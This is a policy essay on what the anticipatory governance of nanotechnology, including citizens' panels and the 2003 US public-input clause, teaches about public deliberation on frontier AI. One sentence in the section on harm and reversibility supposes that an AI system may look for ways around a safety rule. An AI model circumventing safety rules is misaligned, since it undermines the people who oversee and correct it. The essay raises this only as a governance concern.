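# Public deliberation on advanced AI: lessons from the anticipatory governance of nanotechnology

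## What anticipatory governance of nanotechnology was

Anticipatory governance is a society-wide capacity to manage an emerging technology while that is still possible. American social scientists developed the idea in the 2000s, when the US government was spending heavily on nanotechnology. It combined foresight, public engagement and work alongside researchers. Governments funded social research, citizens' panels and placements in laboratories in the hope that society could help steer the technology before its uses settled. That effort now provides practical evidence for anyone organising, commissioning or judging public deliberation on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and firms' work on their successors.

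### Nanotechnology and the American initiative

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, too small to see with a conventional laboratory microscope. The scale matters because materials this small take on new electrical, optical, mechanical and magnetic properties, as Lane and Thomas Kalil explained in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The National Academies' *A Matter of Size* (2006) described nanotechnology as an enabling technology with no single defined use. In practice the word covered stain-resistant trousers, particles in sunscreen, carbon nanotubes, drug delivery, and the distant hope of machines that would assemble goods atom by atom.

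The physicist Richard Feynman had expressed that hope in a 1959 lecture. Around 1990 researchers at IBM spelled the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms, and the field grew quickly afterwards. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, counted 378 scientific papers with "nano" in the title in 1990 and 23,015 in 2003, though they suspected that some scientists had relabelled their existing work to attract money.

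President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000. The White House requested $497 million across six agencies for fiscal year 2001, up from $270 million the year before (*President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative*, 2000). The request included $28 million for workforce training and for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI research). Actual spending on ELSI research was far lower. According to Lane, Congress provided $422 million in total, while the National Science Foundation's *NNI at 20 years* puts the first annual budget at $464 million. By 2007, the programme coordinated 25 departments and agencies (Roco, *National Nanotechnology Initiative*, 2007).

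In *Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California*, Clinton (2000) promoted nanotechnology by asking his audience to imagine materials with ten times the strength of steel at a fraction of the weight, the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and tests that could find a tumour only a few cells across. Lane, Clinton's science adviser, and Kalil recalled that the White House had worked with researchers to find goals that were ambitious, plausible and easy to explain to the public. Clinton admitted that some of these goals would take 20 years or more. He also told the scientists and officials that they had to involve the public in "a great debate" about how to use such powers.

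The public had no part in the decision to launch the initiative. Sarewitz and Woodhouse complained in *Small Is Powerful* that the committees that chose to remake the world with nanotechnology drew on a small group of technical experts, mostly male, upper middle class and North American. Social scientists were missing too. Bennett and Sarewitz searched the social science and humanities indexes for the 1990s, found almost no academic interest in the subject, and concluded that federal money had created the field of study.

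### Grey goo and the call for a moratorium

The engineer Eric Drexler devoted most of his book *Engines of Creation* (1986) to the promise of "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything out of molecules, including copies of themselves. In one chapter he warned that such machines might outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Specialists called this the grey goo problem.

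Few people outside the field paid attention until April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, took up the warning in an essay in Wired (2000). Joy argued that self-replicating machines and organisms, unlike bombs, could multiply after a single accident and cause a catastrophe. He also expected the means of destruction to be cheap and widespread, because private firms were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. He concluded that people should give up certain lines of research.

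Scientists mostly rejected the scenario. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, said that self-replicating nanobots would never be real. Sarewitz and Woodhouse answered that Joy's predictions were no less reasonable than the promoters', and that Joy, unlike many of the researchers, had no funding at stake. This is a fair complaint about a double standard, but it doesn't make grey goo more likely. Joy's essay helped to make nanotechnology a public subject. Bennett and Sarewitz found 183 mentions of the word in the popular press in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They attributed the rise partly to Joy and partly to the launch of the initiative and universities' publicity. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which swarms of nanobots attack people, became a bestseller.

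A more practical objection came from the ETC Group, an activist organisation that had earlier fought genetically modified crops. Its 80-page report *The Big Down* (2003) sought to widen the debate from genes to atoms. The group wanted governments to stop commercial production of new nanomaterials until there had been an open international review of their effects on health, the environment and the economy. It also wanted a halt to all research on molecular manufacturing, the assembler idea, as Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported. Some journalists did not distinguish between the two demands. *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*, in Times Higher Education, reported a call for a moratorium on research. The ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003), which followed in April, made the narrower argument that companies were scaling up production of nanoparticles while the group could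 find no rules in Europe or North America to protect workers or consumers.

In a Taipei Times story (2003), Kevin Ausman, who helped run a federally funded nanotechnology centre at Rice University, credited ETC with being the first non-scientific group to take up the toxicity of nanomaterials. But he was dismayed that it mixed this concern with warnings about "green goo", a version of the runaway scenario involving living material instead of machines.

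### Why officials feared another fight over food

Officials feared a backlash against nanotechnology by analogy with the backlash against genetically modified (GM) food in Europe. *New Technologies* (Moore, 2003), a talk to US government scientists in September 2003, listed signs that it might happen again. British newspapers were reporting that Prince Charles, a prominent critic of GM food, was worried about grey goo, and the British science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had declared that the government would not let the same thing happen to nanotechnology. Moore, an adviser at the National Science Foundation, had looked for evidence of public alarm and found none. In the only surveys she knew of, more than half of Europeans and about a third of Americans said they did not know whether nanotechnology would make the future better or worse.

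Moore thought that trust explained the GM dispute. In a 2001 poll, 52 percent of Americans had said that GM food was unsafe and 93 percent had wanted labels, yet Americans went on eating it because they trusted their food regulator. Britons had lost trust in theirs in 1996, over mad cow disease. Shoppers had also seen no benefit in GM food and had no way to avoid it. She advised governments to involve the public at early decision points and pay for research into possible harms, and companies to sell the "cool" and "life-saving" products before the "yuckier" ones.

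British social scientists read the same history differently. For *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues interviewed people who had helped to regulate GM crops in the 1990s. The British advisory committee had judged one crop at a time and considered only direct risks to health and the environment. Its former chair, John Berringer, explained that one insect-resistant variety on a small share of the country's farmland would do little harm to birds, but that the effect would be enormous if every farmer grew such crops. No one was responsible for assessing the combined effect. People also worried about corporate control of the food supply, losing the choice of what to eat, and decisions that governments and firms seemed to have taken already. Because none of these concerns counted as a risk, people had to express them through the public argument about safety.

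These two readings lead to different kinds of public engagement. For Moore, a panel succeeds if it helps the public trust the regulator. For Kearnes and colleagues, a panel limited to discussing safety repeats the original mistake, because people also want to discuss who controls a technology and what it is for. Both readings could be true of the GM case. Kearnes and colleagues warned against comparing GM directly with nanotechnology, since the two came from different disciplines and differed greatly in scope.

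### Noticing and adjusting instead of predicting

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the standard account of the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows its effects. By the time people know them, change is hard because firms, habits and laws have formed around the technology. One response is upstream engagement, which means asking the public about a technology before funders and firms have settled research priorities and products. This alone doesn't resolve the dilemma, because the discussion happens when people know least about the technology's effects.

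David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz, two American scholars of science policy, proposed a way to deal with this ignorance. Their paper *Real-time technology assessment* (2002) described both halves of the dilemma without naming Collingridge. They held that the course of a technology is largely unpredictable, and that a technology becomes harder to change once it is deeply embedded in society. They asked whether anyone needed to know in advance if the government's vision of nanotechnology was more accurate than Joy's.

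Proponents of anticipatory governance argued that a society can govern a technology without predicting its course. Nobody can predict an individual hurricane far ahead, but building codes, land-use planning and emergency services still reduce the damage. The US central bank steers the economy by changing interest rates slightly and watching the result. In both cases people decide in small steps, observe, and correct. This method depends on good monitoring, so a society needs a standing ability to notice a technology's effects and adjust its course.

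Small steps and corrections work when people can survive and undo their mistakes, but in the case Joy had raised, a single accident could be irreversible, and people would notice it too late to correct it. Guston and Sarewitz conceded that their approach favours manageable consequences without ensuring them, and they did not say what to do about the exceptions.

Guston and Sarewitz argued that existing institutions fell short. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1974 to 1995, was isolated from the laboratories and generally waited for a political request before it studied anything. Research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), which grew up around the Human Genome Project in the 1990s, had little connection to scientists' decisions or to science policy. Guston and Sarewitz wanted social research to run alongside the science from the outset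 and feed back into it, an approach they called real-time technology assessment.

### The four parts of real-time technology assessment

Guston and Sarewitz described four kinds of work, which would go on at the same time and inform one another.

Researchers study how people responded to earlier technologies to learn which questions to ask about the new one. Guston and Sarewitz used the example of artificial cells that might one day deliver drugs or clean up pollution. Researchers could compare these cells with medical implants, from prosthetic limbs to transplanted organs, or with GM organisms, which Europeans had accepted in medicine and resisted in farming. The choice of comparison affects what researchers look for, and Guston and Sarewitz acknowledged that much depends on choosing well.

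*Mapping research.* Researchers use publication databases and interviews to establish who is working on what, and repeat the exercise as the field changes. The scientists on the map check it. Researchers need the map to know which laboratories are worth approaching.

*Tracking opinion* is meant to give early warning. Researchers analyse media coverage, study people's concerns and hopes, and run surveys over time. Guston and Sarewitz's example was an idea then in preliminary design, artificial zeolites, which are crystals with pores that chemists can make to a chosen size and shape. Zeolites designed to trap a particular pollutant could be released into dirty air, where they would float and clean it. People would welcome cleaner air but not breathing in crystals, and they would also want to know what happened to the crystals in soil and water. Studying opinion at this stage could identify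 what Guston and Sarewitz called potential "showstoppers" before there was "a show to stop".

*Assessment with the public.* Experts assess the likely effects and write scenarios, which lay people then discuss with the scientists. In the zeolite case, the chemists would hear the worry about inhalation while they could still choose a different material or use it differently. The researchers also record what the meetings change.

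From the last step, Guston and Sarewitz hypothesized that deliberation with the public would lead researchers to change their priorities and directions to enhance desirable effects and reduce undesirable ones. They called this hypothesis testable and sketched a possible test. Social researchers work with a laboratory to write a first scenario of a technology's future, S. Scientists and lay people then meet and produce altered versions, S′ and S″. The scientists discuss these with colleagues and may choose different research questions or applications, while both groups keep diaries or give interviews. If the technology then develops along the lines of S′ or S″ instead of S, the social researchers document the difference.

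This sequence is a loose experiment. The organisers write the starting scenario, and laboratories change direction for many reasons, including money and failed experiments. A convincing test would need similar laboratories that had no contact with the public, for comparison. Guston and Sarewitz presented the sequence as idealised and suggested starting with pilot projects. They also expected trouble recruiting people, since a technology without products may be too abstract for them to care about, and thought organisers might have to pay participants.

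### Foresight, engagement and integration

In the 2002 article, Guston and Sarewitz wrote that technological change was unpredictable and therefore not subject to "anticipatory governance". Within a few years they and their colleagues had adopted the phrase for their own programme, and a handbook chapter, *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008), set out its three activities. The change in meaning depends on how "anticipate" is understood. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) traced the word to Latin roots that mean taking something into possession beforehand, and linked it to "capacity" rather than "predict". It placed anticipatory governance between two extremes, simply going ahead with a technology and banning it. The options between them include licences, liability rules, treaties, safety standards, codes of conduct,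 public education and protest.

Anticipatory governance was tried out mainly at the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, which Guston directed. The centre dates from October 2005, according to nanoHUB's *Toward Anticipatory Governance*, and was one of two such centres the National Science Foundation funded after Congress passed a 2003 Act calling for public input.

Foresight meant preparing several plausible futures for people to discuss, without claiming that any would come true. The centre's staff wrote short scenes based on the scientific literature and asked researchers to remove technical errors. They also ran workshops with laboratories. One group was developing a table-top device to detect disease from small samples of blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appear. Guston, the centre's director, reported that the group's scientists changed the focus of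 their research after the workshop. The 2002 hypothesis predicts this kind of effect, but the evidence is from one laboratory, and Guston's own centre ran the workshop. Critics objected that speculation about far-off uses can distract from present ones.

Engagement meant a two-way exchange between scientists and the public. Some of it was modest, such as a monthly science café in Phoenix that drew 40 to 50 people. The most ambitious event was a national citizens' forum in 2008, which its organisers modelled on the Danish consensus conference. That is one of three formats that matter for what follows:

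- In a consensus conference, a small lay panel studies a subject, questions experts and writes agreed recommendations.
- In a citizens' assembly, a larger panel learns about a subject, deliberates and makes recommendations, usually over several weekends. Organisers choose its members by sortition, that is, by lottery, usually with quotas so that the panel resembles the population.
- In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people before and after its members study and discuss a subject, and measure how opinions change.

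Integration meant close collaboration between natural and social scientists. Its most distinctive form was socio-technical integration, in which social scientists or humanists work in laboratories and raise social questions as researchers make daily decisions. One project trained ten doctoral students for twenty such laboratory studies in North America, Europe and East Asia.

Guston insisted that the three activities depend on one another. A public panel needs scenarios to discuss, and a social scientist in a laboratory needs some knowledge of what the public values. He also acknowledged that the centre existed to research and demonstrate these methods, and that nobody had yet taken on the job of running a citizens' forum meant to influence policy directly.

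In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston replied to three further criticisms: that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that scholars who worked so closely with scientists became complicit in their hubris. The surveys Moore cited in 2003 lend some support to the second. Guston claimed only that changing who gets to offer visions of the future can help steer research towards humane ends, even if it may not solve the problem of governing technology.

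The Arizona centre held its closing event in May 2016. NISE Net, a network of science museums that had worked with it, reported 110 participants and said the university was opening a new institute and school to continue the work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2000 | Clinton announces the National Nanotechnology Initiative |
| April 2000 | Joy publishes the essay that popularises the grey goo scenario |
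| October 2000 | Fiscal year 2001 opens, the initiative's first |
| 2002 | Guston and Sarewitz propose real-time technology assessment; Crichton publishes *Prey* |
| January 2003 | The ETC Group publishes *The Big Down* and repeats its call for a moratorium |
| 2003 | Congress passes the nanotechnology Act |
| October 2005 | The Arizona State centre begins work |
| 2008 | The centre runs its national citizens' forum; Barben and colleagues publish their chapter |
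| May 2016 | The centre holds its closing event |

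## How nanotechnology and frontier AI differ as subjects for public deliberation

In October 2023, seven years after the Arizona centre closed, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley of Arizona State University argued in a Nature Nanotechnology commentary that people working on AI were failing to apply the lessons of nanotechnology. They also published a version for general readers in The Conversation. In the early 2000s, Maynard had co-chaired the US government's working group on nanotechnology's effects on health and the environment.

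### The case for the comparison

Maynard and Dudley thought nanotechnology and AI had little in common but posed surprisingly similar problems. Promoters of each promised that it would transform the economy, while critics worried about jobs, immediate harm to people, and extinction. Nanotechnology also met organised opposition, including a bombing campaign against its researchers by environmental extremists. Maynard remembered the work as a game of whack-a-mole, in which every solution seemed to produce a new problem.

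In their account, nanotechnology fared well because the people running it listened to many people who were not experts in it. The results included partnerships across interest groups, agreed technical standards, and work at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They saw AI as far more closed. The White House was prioritising meetings with AI companies' chief executives, and Senate hearings favoured technical experts.

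Standards committees and partnerships consist mainly of professionals and organised groups, so their success is weak evidence for panels of ordinary citizens. Maynard and Dudley also did not compare nanotechnology with a similar field that had managed without broad engagement. Quantum technology may one day provide that comparison. According to *From Nano to Quantum*, governments and companies still dominate the discussion of its effects on society, without the campaign groups and public dialogues that nanotechnology attracted. Maynard and Dudley's best argument, which does not depend on nanotechnology's history, is that people who cannot follow the details of a technology can often understand its implications well.

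Scholars who started from other precedents have given similar advice. *Good governance as a response to discontents?* (Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, 2021) draws six lessons for AI from the literature on emerging technologies. It calls for government, business and civil society to share in governance, and for the state to make public participation possible. According to *Participation at the core* (Nerlich, 2025), the sociologist Alondra Nelson looked to genomics and proposed in *Science* that AI adopt the ELSI model, with community engagement at its centre.

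Writers on catastrophic risk more often look to nuclear weapons and nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that nuclear models dominate proposals about global catastrophe and international security, whereas the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles borrow from product safety law and responsible innovation. The choice of precedent affects whether people consider a role for the public at all. Governments developed nuclear weapons in secret and negotiated limits with one another, so someone who starts from that precedent will probably think of treaties and inspectors before citizens' panels.

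### How nanotechnology faded from public view

In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, the physicist Richard Jones (2011) doubted that nanotechnology was a scientific field. Jones, who had advised a national funding agency, called it a "socio-political project" that politics and culture had largely imposed on scientists. He found no evidence that the established fields grouped under the label had merged or were likely to. He questioned how long the project would last, but expected the underlying sciences to survive it.

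He supported public engagement but thought its sponsors disagreed about what it was for. Many wanted to prevent a backlash, while others wanted to make better decisions about research meant to meet social needs.

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, looked back on nanotechnology in *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, a 2018 post on her blog, Making Science Public. The excitement of 2003 to 2006 had faded, public awareness had never risen much, and the expected outcry had not come. She left open whether this happened despite public engagement or because of it. AI already looked different to her because awareness seemed high, opinion was splitting into enthusiasm and phobia, and people had a long tradition of robot stories to draw on. She advised researchers to study those stories before trying to engage the public.

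The word "nanotechnology" faded as the technology spread. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a writer who had studied nanotechnology in India, gives three examples of its success in daily life: the quantum dots in television screens, the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, and the ever smaller features of computer chips. None of them needs the word "nano" to sell. The essay argues that the name "AI" would be much harder to drop, because the claim that machines can think has defined the field since its founders coined the name for a conference in 1956.

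The nanotechnology panels offer limited lessons for organisers of AI panels. Their members discussed "nanotechnology", a label that few later products carried, and no large controversy tested their recommendations. The record is therefore most useful on how to run a panel and how institutions treat its advice. It offers much less guidance on deliberating about a technology that people already use and argue over, such as AI.

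### Who pays and who decides

Governments paid for much of nanotechnology's development. Funding for the US National Nanotechnology Initiative since 2001 totals more than $45 billion, including a record $2.2 billion requested for 2025, according to its *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget*. The request for 2026 fell to $1.45 billion (National Science and Technology Council, *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget*, 2026).

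Private companies pay for frontier AI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025 alone, about nine times what the US government has put into its nanotechnology initiative in 25 years. The companies' figure comes from *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The comparison is rough because the companies' total includes spending on things other than frontier AI, and the nanotechnology total leaves out industry's own research.

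This difference makes deliberation on AI harder. A government that funds research can act on a panel's advice by changing what it funds, and Jones knew of a British case in nanomedicine where public engagement fed directly into such a decision. To change what a private company does, a government must pass a law, use its buying power or persuade the company. A research agency also loses little by waiting a few months for a panel to report, whereas a company may lose its lead over a competitor.

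Fewer people make the main decisions about frontier AI than about nanotechnology. Nanotechnology research went on in thousands of laboratories, across biology, electrical engineering, materials science and physics. *Just a Cog in the Machine?* explained that this spread makes it hard to devise one approach to the ethical risks of researchers' work. By contrast, a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, decide which of the most capable AI models to train and release. The organiser of a public deliberation on AI can therefore make a short list of the people whose response would matter, which nobody could have done for nanotechnology.

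The public has had trouble getting a response from AI companies and governments. The interviews in *Going public* (2023) showed that people inside commercial AI laboratories valued public participation but found it expensive and scattered across their companies. Participants in this work gained no power over decisions. Computer Weekly reported that Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, told a conference that people had no viable channels for being heard on technologies such as AI. Companies and governments have since commissioned deliberations on AI, with mixed results.

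Frontier AI also differs from nanotechnology in who holds power over it. In 2005 Jones spoke to a gathering of enthusiasts for Drexler's version of nanotechnology and met dot-com millionaires, military-industrial figures and a few congressmen. Twenty years later he wrote in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, on his blog Soft Machines, that people with similar beliefs about technology now commanded hundreds of billions of dollars and directly influenced the US government. Jones rejects those beliefs, and others would describe these people differently, but his point about their influence holds either way. That influence makes public deliberation more urgent, but it also makes decision makers better able to ignore the public.

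### Public awareness and the pace of change

Moore's surveys suggested that many people had no firm view of nanotechnology in 2003. OpenAI alone now has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). The public also helped create generative AI, which *(Un)stable diffusions* (McKelvey, Redden and colleagues, 2024) called "a uniquely public technology" because companies could not have trained its large models without public data and participation.

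Public deliberation is in some ways easier for AI than for nanotechnology because people are more familiar with the subject. Organisers of nanotechnology panels had to explain it from scratch, whereas an AI panel can begin with its members' recent experience of using AI at work. But many members will arrive with firm opinions, and companies, unions and campaigners have strong reasons to try to influence them.

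Daily use of AI can also pull a discussion towards the products people already know. Commenting on Nelson's proposal on Making Science Public (2025), Nerlich noted that most public engagement with AI concerned applications and interfaces, while technical experts in industry kept control of the core mathematical design. A panel on frontier AI has to look beyond current chatbots and ask what companies are trying to build next. It is too late to consult people upstream about products already in wide use, but they can still be consulted about models that nobody has trained yet.

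Decisions about frontier AI come quickly. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). At that pace, newer models could come out before a citizens' assembly that met over several weekends had reported. By contrast, the National Academies review the US nanotechnology initiative every four years, and in April 2026 the government was still considering the recommendations of their latest review, published in 2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council.

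The speed of frontier AI development makes public deliberation both harder and more urgent, although the problem is smaller than the number of releases suggests. Several releases may be versions of one system, and a company's position on which abilities to pursue or what tests to require usually lasts longer than any single model.

### One name for many technologies

Nanotechnology was an awkward subject for public deliberation because the word covered so much. Jones traced its roots to precision engineering, semiconductor physics, molecular electronics, the chemistry of powders and colloids, materials science and the biophysics of single molecules, among others. One contributor to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) described the broadest use of the word as a "grab bag category". Even nanoparticles alone were hard to cover with a single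 rule. *The Evolution of Nanoparticle Regulation* found that rules based only on chemical identity or mass often missed risks, because coatings, surfaces and uses also matter.

The World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who wished his colleagues had worried less about the "ology" and more about which particular things were dangerous. He thought they had probably lost ten years to this vagueness.

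"AI" is as loose a term as "nanotechnology", but "frontier AI" is narrower. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concentrates on the most advanced general systems and leaves out self-driving cars, drones and robots, on the tentative view that existing law can handle them. Organisers can therefore tell a panel fairly precisely what it is discussing. The uses are harder to define, because a single general-purpose model can be used to write software, commit fraud or mount cyberattacks. Nanotechnology panels had to consider many technologies under one name, whereas a panel on frontier AI considers one kind of system with a very wide range of effects. Deliberation on frontier AI seems easier to organise, provided that the panel does not try to cover every effect.

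In a foreword to *Democratic Technologies* (2007), Jones observed that people could not agree on what nanotechnology was but largely agreed that it was goal-oriented research, so they could ask "whose goals?" without settling the definition. The same question applies to frontier AI, perhaps more sharply, since a few companies set the goals.

### How large the harm could be, and whether anyone could undo it

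The harms that regulators actually faced from nanotechnology came mostly from particles, whose toxicity scientists could test and whose sale governments could stop. Particles released into air or water would be hard to collect, but a factory has to make each new batch, whereas software can be copied without one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* described AI systems as infinitely scalable and replicable, and said that the ability to develop them spreads quickly to smaller organisations that governments struggle to observe.

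How far a mistake with AI can be reversed depends on who has copies of the model. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can change or withdraw it within hours, faster than a manufacturer could recall a sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Once the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and no one can recall the copies. A public panel would therefore need to consider a decision to publish weights before the company makes it.

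*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) identified a further difference, describing AI as "a technology which can misuse itself". An AI system may look for ways around a safety rule, which a nanoparticle cannot do even if it is toxic.

Drexler, too, had worried about deliberate misuse. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he explained that he had sketched his worst case because he feared the benefits would dazzle the public too much for it to notice the dangers. According to press reports, he considered non-replicating weapons a far more serious danger than grey goo. But the machines he had in mind have not been built. In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, Jones recalled that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had expected full molecular nanotechnology by about 2025. Jones wrote that it remains largely unrealised, while nobody can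 doubt the huge progress of AI.

A nanotechnology panel in 2005 could reasonably set grey goo aside and discuss particles, but extreme risks are harder to set aside for frontier AI because the systems that worry people already exist and are improving. Deliberation is therefore more urgent, but also harder, since lay members have to weigh the claims of experts who disagree about the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

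### Races, extinction and industrial revolutions

Governments and AI companies present AI as a race between countries, as promoters of nanotechnology did. Jones described how those promoters framed nanotechnology as a race that rich countries might lose to China, and Congress wrote national leadership into the 2003 Act. The 2026 budget report still promised "unrivalled American leadership" and counted AI among the fields that depend on nanotechnology. Talk of a race makes deliberation harder in both cases, because anyone who asks for time to consult the public appears to be helping a rival.

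Fears that nanotechnology or AI could cause human extinction also share a history. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to a 1998 meeting with Kurzweil. The science writer Philip Ball pointed out in *Techno-pipe dreams* that sentient robots were part of what had alarmed Joy, though nanotechnology then seemed the more likely route to catastrophe.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised ethical debate about such distant futures. Jones took up the criticism in 2011, noting that some of the keenest believers in radical nanotechnology were also the most active in discussing how it might destroy the world. Arguing about the catastrophe made the technology seem more plausible. Jones has since applied the point to AI, where he thinks far-off scenarios draw attention away from problems people already have. That concern is fair, and organisers should allow time to discuss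 fraud, jobs and surveillance as well as extinction. But Nordmann's criticism was stronger against nanotechnology, because no laboratory was close to building the machines being debated.

Promoters of nanotechnology promised "the next industrial revolution". In 2002 a US government institute forecast a market of more than $1 trillion by 2015, according to *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* In *Talkin' 'Bout a (Nanotechnological) Revolution*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2008) asked readers to imagine a political revolutionary who made the same claims. He wrote that most people would be outraged to learn that an unelected group planned to reshape society so radically, and he found no reply that defeated the analogy. The analogy applies at least as well to AI companies whose leaders promise to transform the economy, and it is a strong argument for consulting the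 public.

In *Revolutionary and familiar, inevitable and precarious*, Sparrow also points out a contradiction in how enthusiasts promoted nanotechnology. They argued against regulation by calling the technology inevitable, which would make rules useless. When they wanted money or favourable laws, they warned that its benefits might never come without them. If a witness makes both claims to a panel on AI, its members can ask which one the witness believes.

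## Giving public deliberation a legal basis and a budget

A citizens' panel needs someone with the authority to convene it and the money to run it. In 2003, the US Congress provided that authority for nanotechnology by writing public input into federal law, but reserved no money for that input. Research grants to universities separately funded social research and public engagement.

### The public-input clause

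In the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), the U.S. Congress listed eleven activities for the national nanotechnology programme. The tenth was to ensure that officials considered ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns as the technology developed. Congress named four ways to do this: researching the concerns, working on them inside the large nanotechnology research centres, integrating social research with the science "insofar as possible", and providing for public input.

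Congress required "regular and ongoing public discussions" to gather public input, through formats such as "citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events, as appropriate". The job went to the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, a small federal office that serves the agencies in the initiative.

The phrase "regular and ongoing" meant that a single event would not be enough, but "such as" before the examples and "as appropriate" after them left the choice of format to the office. Museum open days are educational events, so the office could comply by holding them regularly, without ever convening a panel that made recommendations.

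Nobody had to respond to the public's recommendations either. The National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that oversees the programme, must take recommendations from the discussions "into consideration", along with the views of industry and academic research groups. But the Council must also tell Congress every year how far the programme has adopted the recommendations of a separate advisory panel, whose members come mainly from universities and industry. Congress did not require a similar account of the public's recommendations, although adding one would have cost almost nothing.

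Some of this discretion was reasonable, because American officials had little experience of consensus conferences in 2003 and a rigid rule could have locked in a bad format. But Congress could have set a minimum number of discussions, required a written reply, and otherwise left the office free to experiment.

Congress also required officials to consider concerns about the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, had sponsored an amendment on "nonhuman intelligence" in committee. He called nanotechnology "every bit as explosive as nuclear technology", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*. Frontier AI runs on chips with nanoscale features, so an official could try to use the clause to convene a panel on it, but that would stretch a law about nanotechnology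 a long way.

### How the clause entered the bill, left it and returned

Langdon Winner, a political theorist who studies technology, made the proposal in testimony to the House Science Committee on 9 April 2003. Talbott and Winner (2003) published a shortened version in the newsletter NetFuture. Winner argued that promoters of a new technology speak first and loudest and often call it inevitable, leaving everyone else nothing to negotiate. He thought nuclear power and genetically modified food had lost public support because their promoters avoided open discussion early on. He asked for inquiries by people with no financial or institutional stake in the answers, and for citizen panels to advise on policy.

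At the same House Science Committee hearing, Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, asked for 5 percent of the nanotechnology budget to go to research on social, ethical and environmental implications. Ray Kurzweil supported her, according to a summary of the hearing.

Sherman then proposed an amendment requiring the 5 percent, and the committee voted it down. The bill it reported on 6 May, the House Science Committee's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), called for research on societal and ethical concerns but did not provide for citizens' panels. The full House let members offer amendments from the floor, and the version it passed on 7 May included panels, so they must have been added then. *House hands over $2.36 billion to nanotech; next stop is the Senate* (2003), in Semiconductor Digest, described a series of small citizens' panels that would look at societal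 and ethical implications. Winner wrote that the panels surprised everybody.

On his blog, Technopolis, Winner recalled hearing over the summer that the Senate's version of the bill had dropped the panels. Critics had claimed, wrongly in his view, that citizen participation in technology assessment did not work. *U.S. House sends nanotechnology bill to Bush for expected signature* (Semiconductor Digest, 2003) reported that negotiators from the two chambers spent about two months on a compromise. The final bill restored public input, and President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December.

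Winner said that the compromise had restored "some of the content". He thought American lawmakers had referred to citizens' panels and consensus conferences on such matters for the first time, and he called this a small step for democracy. He also relayed a warning from Richard Sclove, a campaigner for citizen participation in technology policy, that the National Institutes of Health already held "consensus conferences" that were nothing like the open Danish meetings of lay people. An office could therefore have convened a group of specialists and called it a consensus conference, the term Congress had used. A similar law for AI should define the format, including who sits on the panel.

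The funding proposal and the panel proposal came out of the same hearing, but only the panels were written into law. This is probably because the clause included the words "as appropriate" and took no money from research budgets.

### What the Coordination Office did

The Coordination Office was badly placed to run a national programme of public discussion. Congress gave it no budget for this, and it depended on contributions from the agencies in the initiative. Those agencies also funded nanotechnology research, so they were paying for both the research and any public criticism of it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the contributions came to $3.0 million in fiscal year 2013, about 95 percent of it from five agencies. The money had to cover the office's staff, all its activities and the National Academies' regular reviews of the initiative.

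Congress had also told the office to promote early application of the technology in government and industry. The same few people were supposed to both speed up the use of nanotechnology and ask the public whether and how to use it.

The National Science and Technology Council's 2009 budget report still listed the initiative's working group on public engagement and communication. By 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service, the government had abolished the group. A single coordinator now covered education, engagement and societal dimensions. The Arizona State centre organised the 2008 national citizens' forum, and no agency had commissioned it to inform a decision.

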